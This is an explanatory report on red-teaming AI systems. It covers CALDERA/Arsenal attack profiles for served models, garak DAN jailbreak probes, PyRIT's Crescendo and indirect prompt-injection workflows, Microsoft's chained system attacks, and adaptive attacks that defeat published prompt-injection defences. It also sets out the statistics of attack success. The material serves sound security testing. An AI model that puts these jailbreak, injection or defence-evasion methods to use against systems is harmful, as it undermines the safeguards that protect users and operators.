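| Building and running an attack | 1 | Wrap the model as a Counterfit target and attack it |

TensorFlow is a library for building models, and TorchServe is a program that lets other software query a model over a network. A MITRE ATLAS list dated June 2023 also includes abilities for finding graphics processors and installing machine-learning software. The image classifier is an odd inclusion because an intruder who uses it to sort a victim's pictures is attacking with AI, and the victim need not have an AI system.

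Arsenal's companion plugin, Almanac, adds the ATLAS Navigator to CALDERA, according to MITRE ATLAS's *CALDERA + ATLAS*. The Navigator is an interactive version of the ATLAS table on which a team can mark the techniques in a planned sequence. This helps the team plan a test or explain it to a manager. Almanac carries out no attacks, and marking a technique does not mean that the company can detect it.

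### What an ability file contains

CALDERA stores each ability in a short text file. The sample ability in CALDERA's *Basic Usage* scans for wireless networks. Its file starts with an ID number, a name and a description, followed by the tactic and the technique with its ATT&CK number. The rest of the file contains a command for each operating system.

According to Caldera's *Basic Usage*, each operating system's entry requires only a command. It can also include a payload (a file the command needs), a time limit and a clean-up command. Optional "requirements" set conditions for running the command, and "parsers" extract facts from its output for later abilities to use.

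The file for Arsenal's attack on a served model specifies a Python script as the payload, which builds the Counterfit target and runs the attack. CALDERA supplies the model's address from a fact that an earlier ability collected, so a tester can attack a model without knowing its address beforehand.

An ability must specify how to carry out an attack and may specify how to undo it, but none of these fields describes how to recognise the attack or what telemetry a defender should expect.

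### Two profiles, step by step

MITRE ATLAS's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* documents three ready-made sequences of abilities. The simplest, ML Model Thief, is nearly the same as CALDERA's standard Thief profile, but it searches for eight file extensions commonly used for models. All five of its steps are ordinary ATT&CK behaviour, but it comes closest to testing whether defenders would notice the theft in the Azure case.

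ML Model Evader combines ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model. The documentation does not label its steps individually, so the last column gives the closest match in each catalogue:

| Step | What happens | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CALDERA checks that Counterfit is installed, and installs it if necessary | Set-up, or ATT&CK's Ingress Tool Transfer if the tester installs it on the victim's machine |
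| 2 | The agent lists the network addresses of the machine it is running on | ATT&CK: System Network Configuration Discovery |
| 3 | The agent lists the programs on that machine that are waiting for connections | ATT&CK: System Network Connections Discovery |
| 4 | The agent looks for other machines on the network and scans them for services | ATT&CK: Network Service Discovery |
| 5 | The agent looks for TorchServe, and CALDERA stores the addresses and models it finds as facts | ATLAS: discovery |
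| 6 | CALDERA matches each model to the address that accepts inputs for it | ATLAS: model access |
| 7 | The tester chooses a model and some images, and Counterfit attacks the model | ATLAS: attack staging |

In steps 5 and 6, Arsenal needs access to two TorchServe interfaces. The management interface shows which models the server offers, and the inference interface accepts inputs and returns predictions. If a company blocks staff machines from the management interface, the profile should therefore stop before Counterfit sends any images, which would itself be a useful result.

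In step 7, Counterfit can use HopSkipJump, the similar boundary attack, or CopycatCNN. MITRE ATLAS describes all three as ways to generate adversarial attacks, but CopycatCNN is an extraction attack because it trains a copy of the model. In one of the practice environments, the tester has to add step 7 by hand for each model, so the profile is not fully autonomous.

An intruder who has got this far might also prefer to steal the model and work offline, as Microsoft's red team did in the Azure case. ML Model Evader queries the live server instead, which gives defenders much more to notice. Running ML Model Thief first and attacking the stolen copy would be closer to the Azure case.

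The third profile, Tensormancer, has 11 steps. It looks for graphics processors and saved TensorFlow models, installs Python and TensorFlow on the victim's machine, classifies any images it finds, and sends the collected files out. MITRE ATLAS describes it as a demonstration of the neural-network abilities.

None of the three profiles identifies the attacker or incident it reproduces. MITRE said they drew on publicly available information, a much looser standard than it used for its APT3 plan. The profiles are plausible sequences of documented techniques, so a company that passes all three has not shown that it would withstand any particular recorded attack.

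### Do attackers mix intrusion with attacks on models?

Arsenal's designers assumed that models are usually part of larger systems, and that real attackers will therefore combine conventional techniques with ones aimed at models. They called this their "collected understanding" and referred readers to the ATLAS case studies.

The cases support them only in part. Microsoft's red team combined the two in the Azure case, but the people who attacked Tay, Proofpoint's filter and the tax authority's face-recognition system did not have to break into a network first.

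Arsenal's profiles all assume that an agent is already running on one of the victim's machines, so they show what an intruder could do after getting in. This assumption works best for models that a company keeps on its internal network. For a model that outsiders can query directly, Counterfit alone is often a better starting point, because the tester can skip the network scan and attack the public address.

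The designers were also right that an intruder may want something other than the model's predictions. MITRE ATLAS points out that the victim does not have to host a model, since an attacker may want data or computing power.

### The practice environments

Testers can try Arsenal on ML-Vulhub, a collection of deliberately vulnerable systems. The first example imitates a machine-learning developer's computer that an intruder has already compromised. From there, the intruder can reach a private storage area that holds models and an internal server that runs TorchServe. A demonstration script builds the environment and starts CALDERA with both plugins.

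An important realistic feature of the set-up is that the developer's machine has legitimate access to both the storage area and the server. An intruder who controls the machine does not need to break into either, and a defender cannot treat every connection from it as suspicious. In MITRE ATLAS, the questions for testers are which models they can find and steal, and which services they can attack.

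Those are questions for an attacker, and MITRE ATLAS mentions no monitoring software in the environment. To practise detection, a security team would have to add its own logging. It would also need some legitimate traffic, because even a very crude rule will pick out Counterfit's queries if the server receives no others.

### How much of ATLAS Arsenal covered

MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques and 17 narrower sub-techniques, the nearest available count before Arsenal's release. If each of Arsenal's ten abilities counted as a separate technique, the plugin would cover a third of the 30. Without the four ordinary network abilities and the image classifier, the remaining five would cover a sixth at most, because two of them do much the same thing with TensorFlow files.

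The catalogue then grew quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025, and a May 2026 version of the data (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) has 101 techniques. Arsenal's five abilities would cover about 5% of those.

These percentages make the plugin look worse than it was. One ATLAS technique is searching technical publications to learn how a company uses AI, and a company gains little from testing whether its monitors notice someone reading papers. MITRE also notes that attackers can prepare some attacks offline, which makes them hard to prevent. A fair count would include only techniques that the victim has some chance of blocking or observing.

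Arsenal left out several kinds of attack. None of its documented abilities poisons training data, the attack that organisations feared most in Microsoft's 2020 interviews, or plants a malicious model file for a victim to download. None performs prompt injection either, although ChatGPT had come out about three months before Arsenal.

### Attack success without detection

Arsenal's documentation explains how to find a model, reach it and attack it. It does not explain which logs to check, what a detection rule might look for or how to score a defender's response. When ML Model Evader finishes, the tester knows whether Counterfit found an image that fools the model. The defender also needs answers to the following questions:

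1. Did the scan in step 4 raise an alert?
2. Did TorchServe record the request for its list of models, and which machine made it?
3. Did anyone notice thousands of similar images arriving from one developer's machine?
4. Could an analyst connect the scan to the images?

One company can easily be better than another at resisting attacks but worse at detecting them. Suppose one company has a model that is easy to fool, but its staff isolate the developer's machine within five minutes of the scan. Another company has a model that Counterfit fails to fool after 20,000 queries, but nobody notices any of them. The second company did better judged by attack success alone, but an intruder would probably prefer to attack it because he could keep trying.

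A team using Arsenal can check for itself whether its defences detected an attack. CALDERA records when it ran each command, so defenders can search their own logs for the same minutes and note which steps left a trace. The 2020 interview study had recommended this kind of check. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the study, spoke for Microsoft at Arsenal's launch, but the plugin automated only the attacks.

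### Maintenance since 2023

At the launch, MITRE said that it and Microsoft would keep adding techniques and profiles as researchers documented new attacks. Work on the published code seems to have stopped within months. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to Arsenal's code to 7 August 2023, but its repository data are from November 2024, so there may have been later changes. An undated copy of the project's front page, MITRE ATLAS's *CALDERA plugin*, lists no abilities or profiles later than those of June 2023.

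Arsenal never became a standard part of CALDERA. A copy of CALDERA's front page on Ecosyste.ms lists Arsenal among the plugins that users must add themselves and that the CALDERA team does not maintain.

Arsenal needs Counterfit for its attacks on models. Microsoft updated Counterfit in December 2021, when it also released a framework for assessing AI security risks, described in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). Ecosyste.ms data from March 2025 shows the last change to Counterfit's code on 4 October 2023.

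According to its documentation, Arsenal requires Ubuntu 18.04 or 20.04, versions of the Linux operating system from 2018 and 2020 whose standard support has ended. A team that wants to use it now would need to keep an outdated machine for the tests or repair the plugin first. If an attack then failed, the team would have to check whether a defence had stopped it or the old software had broken.

MITRE has since started again with new code. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes playbooks for attacks on company chatbots and reports that MITRE planned to connect them to CALDERA through new plugins.

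## 2023 to 2025: attack libraries for language models

Arsenal could not attack chatbots, and its attack tool, Counterfit, was poorly suited to adding that ability. Microsoft (2024) still found Counterfit useful for older kinds of model, but concluded that generative AI needed a new tool. In February 2024 it released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. Testers already had garak, a free scanner for language models. The piwheels *garak* page lists releases going back to July 2023. Both programs send large numbers of attacks to a language model and score the answers automatically.

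### What chatbots changed

An attack on a chatbot is ordinary text. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the potential attacker as anyone with internet access and a decent command of a language. The attacker has no original image to stay close to, so the limit ε from the evasion attack no longer applies. Many of the attacks came from users who traded prompts on Twitter and Discord, and security testers also relied on these platforms for advice.

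The success of an attack became harder to define. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but instructions for picking a lock may be acceptable from a locksmith's assistant and unacceptable from a children's homework helper. Derczynski and colleagues argue that an output counts as a failure only once somebody has decided what the model may output.

Developers can also update a hosted language model without notice, sometimes from one day to the next, whereas Skylight attacked a product that a customer could keep on a test machine. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Friday, the company running the chatbot may have fixed it, the developer may have replaced the model, or the difference may be chance.

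### A garak run from prompt to score

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. In garak, a "probe" supplies prompts that try to cause one kind of failure, and a "detector" checks the answers for that failure. A "generator" connects garak to the system under test, which generates the answers. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts before they reach the system, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them.

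Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company's chatbot falls for "DAN" prompts. These prompts, which circulated widely online, tell a model to play a character who can "do anything now". A run might go as follows:

1. The tester gives garak the chatbot's address and selects one DAN probe.
2. The generator sends the probe's stored prompt to the chatbot five times, garak's default, because the answers can differ.
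3. The detector searches each answer for telltale text, such as the character's name or an announcement that the jailbreak worked.
4. Two of the five answers contain such text, so garak marks the probe as failed and reports a failure rate of 40%.
5. garak saves every prompt, answer and result in a report file, and copies the two successful exchanges to a "hit log".

A detector like this may count a polite refusal as a successful attack because it mentions the character by name, and it will miss a chatbot that drops its rules without announcing it. Other detectors use firmer evidence. One probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, since an attacker could publish malware under the invented name. Its detector looks the name up in a public package index.

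A low failure rate can also mean that the model is too weak to understand the attack. In an example from NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, ChatGPT was much more vulnerable than an older GPT-3 model to instructions hidden in unusual encodings, probably because the older model could not read most of the encodings.

Most of garak's original probes worked through a fixed list of prompts, but atkgen generated its own. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies. The trained model then exchanged messages with each target, adjusting its own to the target's replies. A classifier labelled as toxic 1.0% of replies from GPT-3.5, 2.9% from GPT-4 and 26.7% from OPT 6.7B, an open model.

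Version 0.18.0, the current release in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, including some for agents, images and audio. It can test anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools. NVIDIA labels the probes using several outside lists of risks, including the OWASP security project's top ten for language models and the EU AI Act, but not ATLAS. A team that organises its tests by ATLAS technique therefore has to match the probes to the techniques itself.

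### A PyRIT conversation

PyRIT can also send single prompts, but its design makes it easy to run whole conversations. Microsoft's documentation describes interchangeable parts: a "converter" changes messages, a "target" receives them, a "scorer" evaluates the replies, and an "attack" (called an "orchestrator" in earlier versions) coordinates the other parts.

To test whether a personnel chatbot will reveal a colleague's salary, a tester might use Crescendo, a published strategy that starts with a harmless question and works towards the forbidden one in small steps.

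1. PyRIT gives the objective to a second language model, which acts as the attacker and writes an opening question.
2. A converter can change the question, for example by translating it or placing the text on an image.
3. The target sends the question to the chatbot and returns the reply.
4. The scorer judges whether the reply achieves the objective.
5. If it does, PyRIT records a success and stops. Otherwise the attacker model uses the reply to write its next message, and the process repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

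PyRIT stores the conversation, scores and result in a database, but resending the saved messages may not reproduce the attack. If the chatbot answers the second message differently, the third may no longer make sense. Running Crescendo again repeats the technique, but with a new procedure.

A PyRIT target can be a chatbot or another system, such as an online storage account. To test indirect prompt injection, the tester can plant a document in the storage account as the first target, then use a chatbot that reads the document as the second. PyRIT can therefore reproduce much of an attack like the one on the email assistant, if the tester builds the environment around it.

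Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and says it included techniques adapted from garak. By early December the current release was 1.2.1. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page, PyRIT offers a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for human testers and a Python framework for building new attacks. It can also operate a web application through a browser, as a user would. Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into its Foundry platform, where customers can use it to test models and agents.

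### How a scorer's errors change the result

*Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that PyRIT's first scorers searched for fixed text, such as a password or the word "Sorry". Text matching could not handle more complicated objectives, so the team began using a language model as a judge, with written instructions on how to score each reply. The judge sometimes flagged harmless replies that were off-topic or only sounded dangerous. It also missed harmful replies that came with disclaimers and polite wording.

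To measure these errors, Microsoft had people grade several hundred replies and compared their grades with the scorers'. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives the accuracy of several scorers, including two that use GPT-4o as the judge. One counts any reply that is not a refusal as a success, while the other asks whether the reply achieved the attacker's objective. The published percentages fit a set of 395 replies, of which people judged 191 to be successful attacks and 204 to be failures:

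| Scorer | Successes it recognised | Failures it counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal scorer | 183 of 191 (96%) | 58 of 204 (28%) |
| Objective scorer | 134 of 191 (70%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Let s be the true attack success rate, h the share of successes that the scorer recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then, on average:

reported rate = s × h + (1 − s) × f

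Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed, a true rate of 10%. The refusal scorer counts about 96 of the successes but also counts 256 of the 900 failures as successes, so it reports 352 successes, or 35%. The objective scorer counts 70 of the successes and 75 of the failures, so it reports about 15%. That is close to the true rate, even though about half of the successes it reports are false.

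The same formula gives these results for other true rates:

| True success rate | Refusal scorer reports | Objective scorer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 8% |
| 2% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% | 39% |
| 80% | 82% | 58% |

The objective scorer overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The refusal scorer can hide the effect of a repair. If the company cuts the true success rate from 10% to 2%, the reported rate only falls from 35% to 30%, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the repair had hardly worked.

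A team that knows the error rates can work backwards:

s = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

This correction brings the refusal scorer's 35% back to roughly 10%, but the estimate of f comes from only 204 replies and has a standard error of about three percentage points. Changing f by that much in either direction gives a corrected rate of between 6% and 14%. The error rates may also differ for the company's own chatbot, since Microsoft's graded replies cover general subjects such as hate speech, violence and privacy.

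PyRIT stops at the first reply the scorer marks as a success, so longer conversations give the scorer more chances to be wrong. If a chatbot resisted for five turns and scoring errors were independent, the refusal scorer would wrongly report a success in 81% of such conversations, and the objective scorer in 35%. Errors within one conversation are probably related, which would lower both figures. A false success also ends the attack before testers can find out whether a later message would have worked.

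Scorers that grade severity have the same problem, particularly when grading security content. Microsoft's scorer for violent content differed from human graders by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its scorer for software exploits by 0.34. The garak toxicity results also need caution, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one reply in a hundred would account for GPT-3.5's entire 1.0% toxicity rate.

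A tester can avoid some of this by planting an invented secret and checking whether it appears in the reply or on the tester's own server. Simple string matching works well here because nobody has to interpret the result. When replies do need interpretation, the team should read a sample of them, including some that the scorer marked as failures.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, point out that a banking chatbot should be tested with attacks relevant to banking. They also warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, and that comparing different applications by that rate alone can mislead.

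### InjectLab: one test for each technique

A success rate or a list of failed probes does not show which documented techniques a company has tested. *InjectLab* (Howard, 2025), an independent project, tried to organise prompt attacks as ATT&CK organises network attacks. It groups 19 techniques under six tactics, including prompt injection, role override and multi-agent exploitation. Each technique has a small test modelled on Atomic Red Team and written in YAML, a text format for structured data.

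The test file contains an ID, a name, a prompt, and examples of a safe answer and a vulnerable one. The tester picks a technique from a numbered menu, and the program copies its prompt to the clipboard. She pastes the prompt into a chatbot and judges the answer herself. The program does not load the two example answers, so she has to open the file to compare the chatbot's answer with them.

This is simple enough for a classroom and avoids the errors of an automatic scorer, but it leaves out most of what makes Atomic Red Team useful to defenders. The prompt always arrives as a user's message, so the test does not cover the same text arriving in an email or from another agent. Howard describes what defenders might look for, such as repeated questions about a chatbot's instructions, but provides no detection rules they could load into their monitoring software.

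InjectLab's techniques belong to its own matrix and do not use ATLAS's numbers. Howard drew on published attacks and research, but describes the work as based more on "structured conjecture" than on formal research. Running all 19 tests would therefore cover InjectLab's list of techniques, but that list is not a record of what attackers have done.

### Do Promptfoo's presets reproduce ATLAS techniques?

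Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, has presets that use ATLAS's names. A tester can select a preset for one tactic or for all of them. Each preset contains a group of checks, and separate "strategies" determine how to deliver the attacks, for example by encoding them or trying several jailbreaks.

Promptfoo's guide, titled MITRE ATLAS, lists 16 tactics. It has checks for 15 of them and openly marks the other, AI Model Access, as a gap. The guide explains the presets for six tactics, and five of those show how far the checks resemble ATLAS:

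| ATLAS tactic | What the attacker is doing | What the preset checks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information to plan an attack | Whether the chatbot reveals its instructions, internal policies, user roles or competitive information | Partial: covers only what the chatbot can reveal |
| Resource Development | Making, buying or taking over tools and infrastructure | Whether the chatbot helps with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons | Label only |
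| Initial Access | Getting a first foothold | Indirect prompt injection, database and system commands, exposed debugging functions | Close for some techniques |
| AI Attack Staging | Preparing an attack on a model | Hidden characters, false statements, excessive freedom to act, indirect prompt injection | Partial |
| Exfiltration | Stealing data | Leaks of personal data and hidden instructions, including through indirect prompt injection | Close in aim |

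Resource Development is the clearest mismatch, because an attacker rents servers and builds tools outside the victim's system, and a chatbot's refusal to discuss illegal drugs has no bearing on that.

Promptfoo also says its checks correspond to six specific ATLAS techniques, including poisoning training data. However, the presets select checks by tactic, and none of the checks listed for the six tactics in the guide alters training data. The presets have little in common with ATLAS beyond its labels, though a few checks come close to its techniques. They are a convenient way to choose a broad range of tests, but a company that passes them all cannot say it has tested itself against 15 of ATLAS's 16 tactics.

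### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

A chatbot can pass all these tests while the application around it remains easy to attack. By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attacks on whole systems often work better than attacks on the model alone.

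In one operation, the testers first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script and extracted private user data. Testing the first step alone would have exposed only some function names, which might have looked like a minor leak.

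In another case, the flaw was unrelated to the model. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. The testers uploaded a malicious video file that made the application request internal resources for them. Microsoft fixed this by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network. All three techniques came from ATT&CK, so a library of prompt attacks would not have covered them.

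Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT heavily and say it let them test much more than they could by hand. They still rely on people to choose the risks, design attacks on whole systems and judge specialised answers. Language models judge simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity.

Their evidence for testing whole systems is the team's experience and a few examples. They do not report how often system attacks succeeded where model attacks failed, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The two examples still show that testing the model alone can miss serious problems.

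The paper describes AI red teaming as emulating real-world attacks, but its five case studies imitate general types of people, such as a scammer or a distressed user, and none reproduces a particular recorded attack. Each case study lists the system, the person the team imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, and maps the techniques to ATLAS or ATT&CK where possible. The case studies have no entry for what the product's monitoring recorded or whether anyone responded.

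### What each tool replays and records

| Tool | Documented attacks it can replay | New attacks it can generate | What it records | What the defender saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Stored prompts, including some that real users circulated | Yes, with adaptive probes and altered prompts | Prompts, answers and detector results | Not recorded |
| PyRIT | Stored prompts, and longer attacks that the tester assembles | Yes, including whole conversations | Conversations, scores and attack results | Not recorded |
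| InjectLab | One stored prompt for each of its own techniques | No | Nothing: the tester reads the answer | Not recorded |
| Promptfoo's ATLAS presets | None as a complete attack | Yes, by combining checks with attack strategies | Test results | Not recorded |

garak's DAN probes come closest to a ready-made replay, because people really used those prompts against chatbots. Its probe for stealing conversations draws on a security researcher's published attack on Bing Chat. Both reproduce the message to the model, without the surrounding accounts, documents or network. PyRIT is better suited to a full emulation plan because it can use several targets in sequence, but the tester has to find the incident and write the steps.

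Newer tools focus on generating attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era (2026)* presents an agent that takes an objective in everyday language, then assembles the attacks, runs them and writes the report. This saves time when a team is looking for unknown weaknesses. For emulation, the team would also have to check that the agent followed the documented attack.

As with Arsenal, the team has to search its own telemetry to learn what the defenders saw. It can put a different harmless marker in each test prompt or planted document, then look for the markers in the chatbot's logs, the records of tool calls and the alert system. If the marker from a planted document appears in the chatbot's answer but nowhere in the logs, the company is not recording what its chatbot reads.

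## What a replayed attack proves: chance, model updates and attackers who adapt

Suppose the company with the email assistant makes a repair, and the emulation team's malicious email then fails. The repair may have stopped it, but chance or a model update could also explain the failure. Even if the repair did stop this email, an attacker could write a different one. This is the main objection to replay, and researchers who design new attacks for each defence have collected a lot of evidence for it.

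### How little a failed attack proves

SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (2025) points out that the same prompt, run 15 times, can get 15 different answers. One success therefore proves that an attack can work, but an attack that fails once may still succeed when it is run again.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

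1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An attack that works 2% of the time will probably fail in a demonstration, but an intruder who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

Now suppose the team makes 50 attempts and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

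p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. If the true success rate were 5.8%, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success, so 50 failures do not rule out an attack that a patient intruder could rely on. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and bringing it below 1% takes 299. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) does the same calculation for attacks on computer processors but gives 58 and 298, apparently because it rounds down.

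### Did the model update change anything?

Suppose the malicious email succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts before a model update and in 5 of 50 afterwards. The rate seems to have fallen from 24% to 10%. A Wilson interval, which *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) uses for attack success rates, shows how uncertain each figure is. For S successes in N attempts, with p̂ = S/N and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

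[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

This gives 14% to 37% before the update and 4% to 21% after it. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap a little, so the team uses Fisher's exact test to compare them directly. The test calculates how often chance alone would divide the 17 successes at least this unevenly between two sets of 50 attempts. That would happen about 11% of the time, so the team cannot yet say that the update helped. With 200 attempts on each side and the same two rates, chance would produce the gap less than 0.1% of the time.

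False alarms also become more likely when a team replays a whole library of attacks. If it tests 100 attacks after an update that changed nothing, and treats any result with less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance as a real change, it can expect up to five false alarms. The simplest remedy is to rerun the attacks that raised an alarm and judge them on the new attempts alone.

### When attempts are not independent

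All these calculations assume independent attempts. Suppose the 50 failures came from running each of five emails ten times. If every email either always works or always fails, the team has only five observations, and five failures give an upper bound of 45%. Most emails will be less predictable than this, but the team should still report the results for each one separately.

An assistant with a memory can also carry information over from one attempt to the next. *HAVE* (2026), which tests exploits against ordinary software, restores the machine from a snapshot before every trial. The equivalent for an assistant is to start each trial with a new conversation, an empty memory and a fresh copy of the mailbox.

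The formula also goes wrong when some attacks are much stronger than others. For example, 100 attacks might have an average success rate of 2%. If each one works 2% of the time, about 87 will succeed at least once when each is tried 100 times. If two always work and the rest never do, only two will succeed, however many times the team tries.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which may have a similar explanation. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent and had the same 4.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The model probably resisted some attacks far better than others, although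 the attacker was also learning from its failures, which this calculation does not account for.

"Attack success rate" can mean several things, and comparisons often mix them up. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a study that credited one jailbreak method with 89% success and a rival with 31%. The first method got 392 attempts at each harmful request, while the rival got one. They also sent 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. Without any jailbreak, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

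Averages can also mislead. *Cortex* (2026) separates the share of all attempts that succeed from the average of each attack's success rate. If one attack succeeds in 45 of 90 attempts and another in none of 10, 45% of all attempts succeed, but the average across the two attacks is 25%. A measure that counts any success among several attempts can reach 100%, after which it can't show whether individual attacks are still improving. This happened in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), where at least one of eight attacks eventually worked for every objective.

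### What a repeat has to hold constant

A replay repeats an earlier test only if the target is the same in every respect that could affect the result:

| What to fix | How a change could affect the email attack | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A new model may refuse the hidden instructions, or understand them better | The dated version name and the date of the test |
| System instructions | A new warning about untrusted text may stop the attack | The full text |
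| Tools | The assistant may lose its search tool, or start asking permission to use it | Each tool's description and permissions |
| Retrieved documents | The search may no longer return the malicious email | A copy of the mailbox and the order of the search results |
| Sampling settings | More randomness makes answers more varied | Temperature, length limit and any random seed |
| Filters | A new filter may remove the email before the model reads it | Version and thresholds |

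Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% across most settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Lowering the temperature makes a replay easier to repeat, but if customers use a higher setting, the team will not be testing the chatbot as customers use it.

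A test of a model update should change only the model. If the developer still offers the old version, the team can alternate attempts between the old and new versions, so that any change in the filters or the search index affects both. Once the developer withdraws the old version, the team can't repeat the earlier test and can compare the new version only with the saved results.

### Exact replay and re-creation

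An exact replay sends the recorded text again, changing only details such as names and addresses. A re-creation reproduces the behaviour with new text. For the email assistant, that would be a differently worded email that steals data in the same way.

Exact replay is better for checking a repair. If the old email worked regularly before the repair and never works afterwards, with everything else unchanged, the repair is the likely reason. But only a re-creation would show whether the repair only blocks the old wording.

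A failed re-creation is harder to interpret, because the team may have written a worse email. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, requires each one to differ from all the originals it started from. Its new attacks usually got past defences that had stopped the originals, but in a few cases did worse.

Either kind of test needs an undefended system for comparison. AutoDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so nearly any defence would have scored close to perfect.

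### Attacks designed to beat a particular defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Researchers studying image classifiers came to expect such tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that almost nobody tested defences this way in 2017, about a third of designers did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then broke all 13 recent defences they examined.

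Most designers had run adaptive attacks and still missed the weakness. Many had replayed an adaptive attack that beat some earlier defence, without redesigning it for their own.

One of the 13 defences made the model's output jump abruptly after tiny changes to the input. This destroyed the gradients, so attacks that follow gradients failed, but other search methods could still find adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one has to be designed for a particular defence.

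Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that designers of defences for language models were repeating the old mistakes. Most tested against fixed lists of known attacks or against generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences of four types:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
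- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

All their attacks propose some text, score the result, keep the best candidates and repeat. One version uses gradients, another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third has a language model rewrite promising attacks, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

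They tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents with tools. The table compares its fixed attack with the rewriting search on 80 scenarios:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
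| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Successful searches against Gemini typically took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. The other defences did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, and attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ worked every time.

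Replay does especially badly in the GPT-5 Mini columns, where the fixed attack scored 0% against every defence and also against no defence. A team relying on it would have learned nothing about any of these products. The adaptive search does show differences between them. Spotlighting cut its success from 75% to 47%, which fits poorly with the paper's remark that such defences add no robustness. But the search ran only once per scenario, and results varied a lot between runs.

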